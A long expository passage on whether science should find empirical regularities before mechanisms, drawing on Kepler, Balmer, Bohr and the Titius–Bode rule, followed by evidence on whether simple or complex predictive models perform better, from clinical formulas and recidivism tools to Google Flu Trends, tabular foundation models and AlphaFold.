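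Interventions often act on the details that a coarse law omits. Transtrum and colleagues note that mutations change individual genes and drugs target specific proteins, so a reduced model is of limited use unless it shows how its parameters depend on those of the original. Their method shows this, but a strong drug might still push a cell out of the range in which the omitted reactions were negligible. In sickle cell disease, a change to one of the 146 amino acids in a part of the haemoglobin molecule hardly alters the protein's average composition, but it makes the molecules clump together and deforms red blood cells. Similarly, deleting the word "not" from a contract has almost no effect on its word frequencies but can reverse what it requires.

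Experiments can sometimes show which details matter when nobody can derive the answer. The LessWrong user johnswentworth imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. Billions of things might affect it, including the phase of the moon and the footsteps of distant foxes. The scientists find that if they hold about a dozen variables fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time. They learn that everything else that varied between runs makes little difference, though they don't know why. Gravity didn't vary, so their result might not hold on the moon. Economists usually can't rerun history with a dozen variables fixed, so they have to look for relations that stay stable while other things change.

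## The case for finding regularities before mechanisms

Some researchers think that any science of a complex subject should start by finding empirical regularities, meaning stable relations between measured quantities, and only then ask what produces them. One reason is that people can invent many mechanisms to explain the same rough facts, but a precise regularity rules most of them out. Isaac Newton held that no science could reach certainty if a hypothesis were accepted as true merely because it was possible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*). The best evidence for this approach comes from the history of physics, and Simon and colleagues list neural network scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hubble.

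### From Kepler to Newton

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found three rules in the recorded positions of the planets. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third rule relates a planet's period $T$, in years, to its mean distance $a$ from the Sun, in astronomical units (the Earth's mean distance is 1):

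$$T^2 = a^3$$

Jupiter's distance is 5.20, so its period should be about 11.9 years, which is correct.

None of these rules mentions a force, but they imply one. A planet that moves in a circle of radius $r$ accelerates towards the centre at a rate of $4\pi^2r/T^2$. If $T^2 = kr^3$, where $k$ is a constant, this becomes

$$\frac{4\pi^2 r}{kr^3} = \frac{4\pi^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

so a planet twice as far away accelerates a quarter as much. In 1684 Newton proved that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times whenever the force on it points towards a fixed centre. He also proved that a force that weakens with the square of the distance will hold a planet in an ellipse.

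According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, astronomers had not settled on Kepler's rules before Newton explained them, contrary to the usual story. Newton knew of seven ways to calculate planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, and only two of them used Kepler's area rule. Kepler's own calculations sometimes missed a planet's position by a quarter of the Moon's width. Even the ellipse was uncertain, because Mars's orbit is only 0.4 percent narrower than it is long. Kepler's rules weren't clearly more accurate than the alternatives, so astronomers relied partly on Newton's theory to choose among them.

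Newton's theory also showed that the rules were slightly wrong. The planets pull on each other and on the Sun, so no planet moves in an exact ellipse or follows the same path twice. Jupiter's own mass shortens its period by about 0.05 percent, or two days in twelve years. Still, according to AccessScience, the third rule also holds for the moons that Galileo discovered around Jupiter and those that astronomers later found around Saturn. Callisto, for example, is 4.46 times as far from Jupiter as Io, so its period should be 9.4 times as long. Io's period is 1.77 days, which gives 16.7 days for Callisto and matches the observed value.

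Newton gave a law for gravity but declined to guess at a mechanism by which the Sun could act on a planet across empty space. His main rivals followed Descartes, who had started with a mechanism, vortices of matter that carried the planets around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics disputed Newton's theory for most of the eighteenth century because it lacked such a mechanism. The opposition ended after the theory accounted for the planets' departures from Kepler's rules. This history is therefore a better example of moving from a regularity to a deeper one than of moving from a regularity to a mechanism.

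Accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct account of the mechanism. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on tens of millions of simulated orbits. The network predicted future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers made no sense, and the force law they implied changed from one sample of data to another. Someone could still have measured the periods and distances in the predicted orbits, found Kepler's third law in them and derived the force as Newton did. To get a theory, a person has to look for regularities in a network's predictions, as Kepler did in the planets' positions.

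### From Balmer to Bohr

Hydrogen in an electrical discharge glows at a few sharp wavelengths, called spectral lines. Physicists first looked for ratios like those between musical notes, but in 1881 Arthur Schuster showed that this approach was inadequate. Johann Balmer, a mathematics teacher at a girls' school in Basel, found a formula that worked.

Balmer started from four wavelengths that Anders Ångström had measured very accurately: 656.21, 486.07, 434.01 and 410.12 nanometres. He found that dividing them by 364.56 gives, almost exactly, 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. If one writes the second fraction as 16/12 and the fourth as 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. Hence

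$$\lambda = 364.56\ \text{nm} \times \frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For $n=3$ the formula gives 656.2 nm and for $n=4$ it gives 486.1 nm. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, reported that it missed Ångström's values by at most one part in 40,000.

For $n=7$ the formula gives 396.97 nm. Balmer had never heard of a line there, and worried that the formula might not apply generally. A colleague then told him that other researchers had already measured this line and several more in the ultraviolet. The formula matched five of these additional lines to within about 0.07 percent, and the remaining gap was mostly due to measurement error. For example, for $n=11$ the formula gives 377.02 nm, the astronomer William Huggins had measured 376.75, and the modern value is about 377.06. The formula also implies that the lines get closer together as $n$ increases,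 approaching 364.56 nm but never passing it.

Balmer could not tell why the formula contained squares or how it might apply to other elements. He correctly guessed that the 4 was the square of another whole number $m$, and that other values of $m$ would give other series of lines, but he kept 364.56 as the constant for all of them. With $m=3$, his formula puts the first line at 833 nm, but the real one is at 1,875 nm. Giunta (2003), in *Balmer spectral series*, gives the correct form, in which the constant is also proportional to $m^2$. Every line Balmer had used belonged to the series with $m=2$, so he couldn't have learned this from his data.

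According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johann Jakob Balmer* (2008), physicists were bewildered about what mechanism could produce such lines. It took 28 years to find one. In 1912 Niels Bohr was developing Ernest Rutherford's idea that electrons circle a small, heavy nucleus. By the known laws of physics, such an electron should radiate energy continuously and spiral inwards. To prevent this, Bohr proposed that an electron's kinetic energy is a constant $K$ times the number of orbits it completes per second. Heilbron, in *The Mind that Created the Bohr Atom* (2013), explains that Bohr didn't know the value of $K$ and so couldn't calculate much. Working backwards from Bohr's figures gives about $0.6h$, where $h$ is Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. The value he needed for hydrogen was $0.5h$.

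Early in 1913 a friend reminded Bohr of Balmer's formula, and he later recalled that everything then became clear to him. The reason is easier to see if one turns the formula upside down:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{4}{364.56\ \text{nm}}\left(\frac{1}{2^2} - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The energy of light is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so each line corresponds to a difference between two energies, and each energy depends on one whole number. Bohr proposed that the electron can have only certain energies and emits light when it drops from one to another. From this and his rule for the orbits he derived the frequency of the light,

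$$\nu = \frac{2\pi^2me^4}{h^3}\left(\frac{1}{n_2^2} - \frac{1}{n_1^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is now the electron's mass and $e$ its charge. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, calculated $3.1\times10^{15}$ per second for the factor in front. The spectrum gives $3.290\times10^{15}$, and he judged the 6 percent gap to be within the uncertainty of the measured values of $e$, $m$ and $h$. Balmer had fitted his constant to the lines, whereas Bohr calculated it from quantities that other experiments had measured.

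Bohr also used Balmer's formula to rule out alternatives. John Nicholson had a theory that matched lines from the Sun's outer atmosphere very well, but Bohr objected that it didn't seem able to produce the laws that Balmer and Johannes Rydberg had found. In a lecture published as *On the Spectrum of Hydrogen* (1914), Bohr argued that sharp lines show that an electron's motion cannot vary continuously, so any acceptable theory had to include jumps.

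Bohr's own theory could be tested on new cases. It implied further series of hydrogen lines in the far ultraviolet and infrared, which physicists later observed. Astronomers had also attributed some lines from the star Zeta Puppis to hydrogen, but Bohr assigned them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Since a helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, the factor in front of the formula for the lines should be four times as large. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nuclei as infinitely heavy, and that allowing for their slight motion raised the predicted ratio to 4.00163.

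The regularity Balmer found outlasted the first mechanism that explained it. Quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's orbits in the 1920s, but physicists still use Balmer's formula with small corrections.

### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun:

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3N, \qquad N = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, \dots$$

This gives 0.4, 0.7, 1.0, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2 and 10.0 astronomical units. The six planets known at the time match these values within about 5 percent, but *Bode's Law and the Missing Planet* notes that the rule needs two special allowances. Mercury gets $N=0$, which breaks the doubling, and the place at 2.8 has to stay empty. The Linda Hall Library's *Johann Bode* says that few people thought much of the rule, because it is not hard to find a series that fits six numbers.

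In 1781, William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2 units, where the rule gives 19.6. Johann Bode publicised the rule and urged astronomers to search the empty place. In 1801, Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the first known asteroid, at 2.77. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, didn't fit. The University of Oregon's *Titius-Bode Relation* gives the rule's value as 38.8, which is 29 percent higher than the actual distance of 30.1. The error was larger for Pluto, which is at 39.5, while the rule gives 77.2.

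Statisticians disagreed about whether the earlier successes were luck. I. J. Good calculated in 1969 that the data favoured a real law by a factor of between 300 and 700. Bradley Efron made a different assumption about how planets would be spaced without such a law, and reduced the factor to 8/5. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, objected that Efron's assumption had no basis in physics. They generated thousands of random solar systems with nine planets each and discarded those in which neighbours were too close to be stable. The stricter they made this requirement, the better the random systems fitted a rule of the form $a + bc^i$, where $i$ numbers the planets. With strict requirements, the real Solar System fitted no better than the average random one.

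Planets' distances can follow a regular pattern simply because planets can't be too close together. Suppose that a planet at distance $r$ has the region between $r(1-V)$ and $r(1+V)$ to itself, and that these regions can't overlap. If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, each is $(1+V)/(1-V)$ times as far out as the one before. With $V=1/3$, the distances double. Looser packing gives a rougher version of the same pattern. When Hayes and Tremaine allowed every system one gap and up to three omitted planets, the Solar System fit much better than the average random one. But astronomers had chosen those exceptions to suit the Solar System.

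Tests of the rule on planets around other stars have given mixed results. Two other researchers had used a general version of it to predict 97 undiscovered planets. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for these planets and found five candidates, fewer than they would have expected if the rule worked, although some planets may have been too small, or their orbits too tilted, to detect. But *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) reports that real systems fit such a rule much better than random ones. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing real systems with 900 artificial ones, and infers that planets influence each other's positions. These results are compatible with Hayes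 and Tremaine's explanation. Planets probably do tend to be regularly spaced, but too loosely to predict where the next one is.

### Could anyone have told the difference?

An astronomer in 1801 had some reason to believe the Titius–Bode rule, because it had passed tests on two new cases, Uranus and Ceres. The tests were fairly weak, though, because neighboring predicted distances from the Sun differ by less than a factor of two. A planet placed at random would have about a 6 percent chance of falling as close to a predicted distance as Uranus does, and about a 4 percent chance of falling as close as Ceres does.

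Precision and the number of free choices would have been more informative, and minimum description length gives a rough way to combine them. If a wavelength could be anywhere in a range that spans a factor of two, stating it to one part in 40,000 takes about 14 bits. Balmer used one line to set his constant and got the other three from the formula, which saved about 42 bits. The six planets' distances span a factor of 25, and stating all six to within 5 percent takes only about 30 bits, or 5 each. Titius's three adjustable numbers (0.4, 0.3 and the factor of 2) took up about 15 of those bits and his special allowances took up more, so he saved at most about 15. Both men also tried an unknown number of formulas, and luck would produce a saving of 15 bits about once in 33,000 attempts and a saving of 42 bits about once in four trillion. Uranus and Ceres added only 4 or 5 bits each to Titius's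 saving.

Astronomers could also have checked whether Titius's rule held beyond the planets. Jupiter's four large moons obey Kepler's third law once one constant is changed, but they don't show the doubling in Titius's rule. Each moon is only 1.6 to 1.8 times as far from Jupiter as the one before it. One can make the rule fit by choosing three new numbers, but with only four moons, that leaves very little to test.

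These checks are useful but not conclusive. Balmer's formula passed them easily, yet his extension of it to other series gave the wrong wavelengths. Kepler's laws and Balmer's formula are also famous because Newton and Bohr later explained them. Kepler had earlier proposed that the gaps between the six planets matched the five regular solids, nested inside one another, and this idea led nowhere. A fair test of the regularities-first approach would have to count such failures too, and nobody seems to have a good list of them.

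### Kinds of regularity

Adam Shimi, who writes about scientific method, distinguishes three ways of compressing knowledge to make predictions. *Summarization* replaces a mass of data with a pattern. *Reduction* derives such patterns from something deeper, so predictions extend to new settings. *Precomputation* works out the consequences of a difficult theory once, in a form others can reuse. For example, chemists use simple rules about electron orbitals because solving the full equations of quantum mechanics for every molecule would take too much calculation.

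In these terms, Kepler's and Balmer's formulas began as summaries, and Newton and Bohr provided reductions. Shimi points out that a reduction can be a general principle, such as the conservation of energy, instead of a cause. Newton's law of gravity seems closer to a principle. A formula's role can also change. Astronomers still start with Kepler's ellipses and then add corrections for the pull of other planets, so the ellipses now work as precomputation. Because Newton's theory gives the size of the corrections, astronomers know when they can ignore them.

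A summary doesn't have to be an equation. Shimi's examples include the sound laws of historical linguistics, which matter here because language is a complex system. Where Latin has *p* at the start of a word, English often has *f*, as in *pater* and *father* or *piscis* and *fish*. By a related law, a Latin *t* should correspond to a *th* sound in the old Germanic languages. Old English had *th* in its word for "brother" but *d* in its word for "father", although Latin *frater* and *pater* both have *t*. In the 1870s Karl Verner showed that the difference depended on which syllable had carried the stress in a much older language. Sanskrit preserves that stress, so linguists could check the exceptions against independent evidence, which Titius lacked for his treatment of Mercury.

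### The mechanists' objection

Many philosophers of biology and neuroscience hold that describing a phenomenon, however accurately, does not explain it. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. Explaining the change means showing how the parts produce it. David Kaplan and Craver apply this standard to mathematical models in a 2011 paper on neuroscience. They argue that a model explains a phenomenon only if at least some of its variables correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between these variables correspond to causal relations.

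One of their cases concerns finger movements. If people wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and speed up, they suddenly switch to a mirror-image movement. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with the equation

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin2\phi$$

where $\phi$ is how far the fingers are out of step. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and $\pi$ for parallel movement. A small disturbance to the parallel movement grows at the rate $a-4b$, so this movement is stable only while $b/a$ is above 1/4. The model assumes that $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. It correctly predicted that the movement would become more erratic just before the switch. Kaplan and Craver still deny that it explains the switch, because $a$ and $b$ don't correspond to anything in the nerves or muscles.

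Defenders of the model can point out that two people who swing their legs while watching each other show the same switch, although they share no nerves. This suggests that the details of the nerves may not matter, and Batterman and Rice argue the same about the details that minimal models leave out. But a mechanist can fairly reply that nobody has shown why the details of the nerves don't matter.

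Looking for regularities first is a proposal about the order of work, so its supporters can accept that the mechanists may be right about the word "explain". Biology offers some support for this order. In about 1950, Erwin Chargaff found that DNA contains nearly equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. He couldn't explain this, but the finding helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out in 1953 that these chemicals pair up in the double helix.

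### When policy acts on a regularity

The economist Robert Lucas raised a more practical problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists had used relations estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these relations depend on how people make decisions, which can change when the policy changes.

The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that the true relation, in percentages, is

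$$\text{unemployment} = 5 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

If inflation varies unpredictably around 2 percent, people will expect 2 percent. Years with 4 percent inflation will then have 4 percent unemployment, and an economist will see a reliable trade-off. But if the government tries to exploit this trade-off by keeping inflation at 4 percent, people will come to expect 4 percent, and unemployment will return to 5 percent. The data were accurate, but they came from a period in which expectations hardly changed. In the United States in 1975, unemployment was above 8 percent and inflation was about 9 percent.

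Lucas's critique is about predicting the effects of interventions, so it gives no reason to distrust a forecast made while policy stays the same. It also doesn't apply to planets, because their orbits don't depend on what people believe about them. Lucas wanted economists to build models on people's preferences and on technology, which he expected to change less when policy does. This is sensible if economists can identify preferences and technology correctly, but they can also give bad advice if their model is wrong about how people decide.

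### Cartwright's reply

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that phenomenological laws, which describe what happens in particular circumstances, are often truer to the facts than the fundamental laws that supposedly explain them. Newton's law of gravity, taken as a description of how bodies behave, is false whenever another force acts. Two electrons attract each other by gravity, but their electrical repulsion is about $4\times10^{42}$ times stronger, so they fly apart. If we add the condition "if no other forces act", the law describes very few real situations. Cartwright thinks fundamental laws explain so much because they leave out what is special about each case.

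Cartwright's argument fits Bohr well, since his orbits were false and Balmer's formula was nearly exact. It fits Kepler less well, because Newton's theory includes the planets' pull on one another and so describes their paths more accurately than Kepler's ellipses do. Most physicists would also say that the law of gravity was meant to give only one part of the total force. Still, Cartwright is right that an explanation isn't automatically more accurate than the regularity it explains, and anyone who only wants a prediction should compare the two on new cases.

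### What a mechanism adds

It is hard to tell from a regularity alone when it will fail. Balmer's formula gave no reason to expect that laboratory tubes would show only 12 of its lines while astronomers saw 33 in the spectra of some celestial bodies. Bohr's theory explains the difference. The diameter of an orbit grows with the square of its number, so an atom that produces the later lines is very large and has enough room only in a very thin gas.

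Even a law without a mechanism can predict something not yet observed if it is deep enough. Newton's law of gravitation did this, although it gave no mechanism for gravity. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed slightly from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and used Newton's theory to calculate that planet's position. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the place he gave. His estimate of its distance was less accurate. He had started from the Titius–Bode rule, an empirical pattern in the spacing of the planets, and his final figure was still about 20 percent too high.

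Newton's theory also predicts the effects of interventions. Kepler's rules describe the orbits that planets have, but an engineer can't use them to calculate what a push will do. Newton's law predicts that a spacecraft leaving the Earth's orbit around the Sun at a speed 10 percent greater than the Earth's (ignoring the Earth's own pull) will enter an ellipse with a period of about 1.42 years. If its speed is about 41 percent greater, it will never return.

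People can use a regularity to intervene successfully without knowing the mechanism, as long as conditions stay the same. From 1795 the British navy gave its sailors lemon juice, which nearly eliminated scurvy, although nobody knew why it worked. Many doctors credited the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and storage and processing reduced it further. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had made voyages shorter. Then in 1875 a British Arctic expedition sailed with plenty of lime juice, and many of its men developed scurvy.

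## Do complex models predict better than simple ones?

People can find a famous case, such as Kepler's laws, Balmer's formula or the navy's lime juice, to support almost any view of what theories should look like. A fairer test is to give simple and complex models the same problem and score both on cases neither has seen. Researchers have run many such tests since the 1950s. Simple models have done surprisingly well at predicting what will happen to individual people, while large models have been decisively better at predicting protein shapes and mostly better at predicting the weather.

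### Simple formulas against human judges

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which both experts and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues did a similar review of 136 studies in 2000. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

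Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He put all the variables on the same scale, reversed those where lower was better, and added them up. This gives every variable the same weight, so there are no weights to fit. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

| What they predicted | Cases | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
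|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 90 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 111 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time. They also predicted better than the fitted weights in the two small samples, but clearly worse in the sample of 861 patients, which was large enough to estimate the weights well. The bias-variance argument predicts this pattern. *Psychological AI* describes a compromise called select-regress-and-round, in which a computer selects a few variables, fits their weights and rounds them, giving up some precision in the hope of better predictions.

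These results, often cited in favour of simple models, show that formulas predicted better than people, but nobody knows how complex a clinician's judgement is. A formula also has the advantage of always giving the same answer to the same case. Dawes's method still needs someone who knows which variables matter and in which direction.

### Predicting what will happen to people

A contest in sociology gave complex models a much better chance. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, asked researchers to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including the child's school grades and whether the family would be evicted. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received the outcomes for half of the families.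 The organisers used the other half to score the 160 teams by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y$ is the true outcome, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average outcome in the training data. Guessing the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was about 11 percent smaller than it would have been from guessing the average. The organisers also ran an ordinary regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. This regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others, so the complex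 models gained very little from thousands of extra variables.

Predictions of crime gave a similar result. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with a linear formula that used two variables, age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). The formula was right about 67 percent of the time and COMPAS about 65 percent. A more flexible, nonlinear model with seven variables was also right about 65 percent of the time.

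The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had stated. It said most of the 137 concern a defendant's needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their formula on the same data they used to build it. That seems wrong, since they repeatedly fitted the formula to 80 percent of the defendants and tested it on the rest. But if the company is right about the six inputs, COMPAS was never a very complex model, and we can learn little from its tie with the formula about whether complex models predict better.

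Dressel and Farid also found that untrained people recruited online predicted about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reproduced this result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, where accuracy was 64 percent for the people, 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for the researchers' own logistic regression. But on three other datasets, the people did worse than the formulas, especially when they weren't told after each guess whether it was right.

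Lin and colleagues' study also shows how much the results depend on the measure of performance. Only 11 percent of the defendants in one of their data sets committed another violent crime. COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, but predicting that nobody would commit one would have been just as accurate. In two other data sets, the researchers gave their regression ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The accuracy of its yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, because nearly everyone's estimated risk stayed below 50 percent. But it got better at ranking people from most to least risky. In one data set, the half it ranked as riskiest contained 80 percent of those who went on to reoffend. A court deciding whom to supervise would care about the ranking, so two variables are enough only for some purposes.

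### One data point against 50 million searches

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were due to flu. Its engineers chose 45 search variables from 50 million queries. The program missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, so the engineers increased the number of variables to about 160. It then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts that by February 2013 the program was reportedly predicting more than double the official proportion of visits due to flu. Google closed it in 2015.

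*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared all the predictions of Google's flu program with a rule that has no parameters, which predicts that this week's proportion of flu visits will equal the latest one reported. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and the program's was 0.38. Those errors were calculated with figures that health officials had later revised, but a forecaster would have had only the first reports. With the first reports, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42, and a regression with two parameters did slightly better than the rule, at 0.24.

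In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the economist Jennifer Castle (2021) argues that the rule predicted better because it adapts to change, and doubts that simplicity was the reason. Suppose that flu visits vary around a constant average with variance $\sigma^2$. A model that predicts this average has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. The rule's error is $2\sigma^2$, because last week's figure contains noise too. Now suppose that the average jumps by $d$ and nobody updates the model. The model's error rises to $\sigma^2 + d^2$ and stays there, whereas the rule's error rises for only one week and then returns to $2\sigma^2$. The rule is therefore better in the long run whenever $d$ is larger than $\sigma$.

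A model that always predicts the same average is also simple, and it would have done badly. Castle adds that the rule fails during exponential growth. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number. In a reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed another simple rule for such periods, which predicts that the latest trend will continue.

Castle seems right, and the comparison was unfair in another way. Until its last update, in 2014, Google's program did not use the latest official report, which was by far the most informative data available. In 2015 Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou combined past reports with search data in a regression that they refitted every week. It beat both Google's program and the rule of repeating the last figure. The searches contained useful information, but for most of the time the program ran, Google's engineers used them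 in place of the official reports when they should have combined the two.

### Many models, equally accurate

Cynthia Rudin has the most developed explanation of why simple models often predict as well as complex ones. She thinks that when many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, using 23 variables to predict whether someone will default on a loan. Seven kinds of model were right between 69.7 and 73.8 percent of the time, with an uncertainty of about 2 points each. An interpretable model that adds up separate risk scores did best, at 73.8 percent, while logistic regression got 73.1 percent and an eight-layer neural network got 72.2 percent. A decision tree with only seven final branches was right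 about 72 percent of the time.

These models differed in how much they relied on each variable. Scrambling a variable that summarises outside estimates of a person's risk raised the boosted trees' error by 18 percent, but the interpretable model's by only 1 percent. So a bank can't conclude from a model's accuracy that it has found the causes of default.

Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it, meaning that the two make nearly the same predictions. If the set of good models can hold ten non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least ten good simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures how large this set is, and *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisy outcomes make it larger. Noise makes flexible models overfit, so the analyst switches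 to a more restricted class, and a larger share of the models in that class are about equally good.

A small calculation shows why noise favours simple models. Suppose that the true pattern says "yes" or "no" for each person, and that chance reverses the outcome in a fraction $\rho$ of cases. A simplified rule that disagrees with the true pattern for a fraction $d$ of people will then be less accurate by

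$$d(1 - 2\rho)$$

If $d$ is 10 percent and there is no noise, the simplified rule is right 90 percent of the time and the true pattern 100 percent. If chance reverses 30 percent of outcomes, the rule is right 66 percent of the time and the true pattern 70 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, even though the rule matches the true pattern no better than before.

The argument depends on every complex model having a simple neighbour. Rudin accepts that this fails for images and language. She says enormous networks dominate there because the problems aren't noisy (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair). For most noisy problems with data in tables, she thinks a model that fits on an index card is enough. She learned this when predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression,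 which had the advantage that engineers could read it and point out mistakes in the data.

More recent comparisons on tables suggest that her claim is slightly too strong. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 real data sets, selected from 1,053. Tabular foundation models did best on the small data sets. These are neural networks already trained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial, and they can predict the missing entries in a new table without further training. On the other data sets, neural networks matched or beat gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. Combinations of different models did better still. However, the ranking is based on how often each model beat the others, so a model can rank high even if it nearly always wins by a tiny margin.

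Other comparisons also show small margins. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives average scores of 0.854 for a foundation model called TabPFN and 0.828 for boosted trees on 49 data sets. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual advantage at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. According to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), the best of these models are now newer versions of TabPFN and a rival called TabICL. Rudin wrote in 2025 that large neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and never could, but they have now made a little. An advantage of 2 percentage points would mean 200 more correct predictions among 10,000 patients. Whether that justifies giving up a readable model depends on the use.

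The first version of TabPFN learned something like Ockham's razor, because its inventors generated its artificial training tables with a preference for simple causal structures. Its success therefore isn't clear evidence against simplicity either.

Choosing among readable models is also difficult. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Two were consistently good at predicting quantities, but no method was reliably best for yes-or-no outcomes, and the researchers couldn't tell from a data set's properties which would predict best. This is roughly what one would expect if many different models are equally good. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train.

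### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a competition held every two years, researchers predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 the neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of backbone atoms with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best group's error was 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold 2 had about 93 million parameters and had learned from some 170,000 known structures. In 2025 the assessors of the most recent completed round reported that there was no group of single-domain targets (those that fold as one unit) on which all predictors failed, and they called predicting the overall fold of such targets nearly solved.

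No compact theory comes close to AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. The laws that govern a protein's atoms are short, but calculating a fold from them takes far too long for most proteins. The Transmitter points out that AlphaFold offers nothing a person could internalise and reason with, so the case for large models is much less clear for understanding than for prediction.

The same competition also shows how much AlphaFold's success depended on data. Laboratories have measured far fewer shapes of RNA, a related molecule, and RNA predictions in that round were usually poor unless a similar structure was already known. Elsewhere in biology, large networks have struggled even against arithmetic. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several in 2025 on what happens to a cell when researchers alter two of its genes at once. The training data covered 100 single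 changes and 62 pairs, and the test used another 62 pairs. None of the networks beat the simple method of adding up the effects of the two single changes. (Other researchers have since argued that the error measure was unfair to the networks.)

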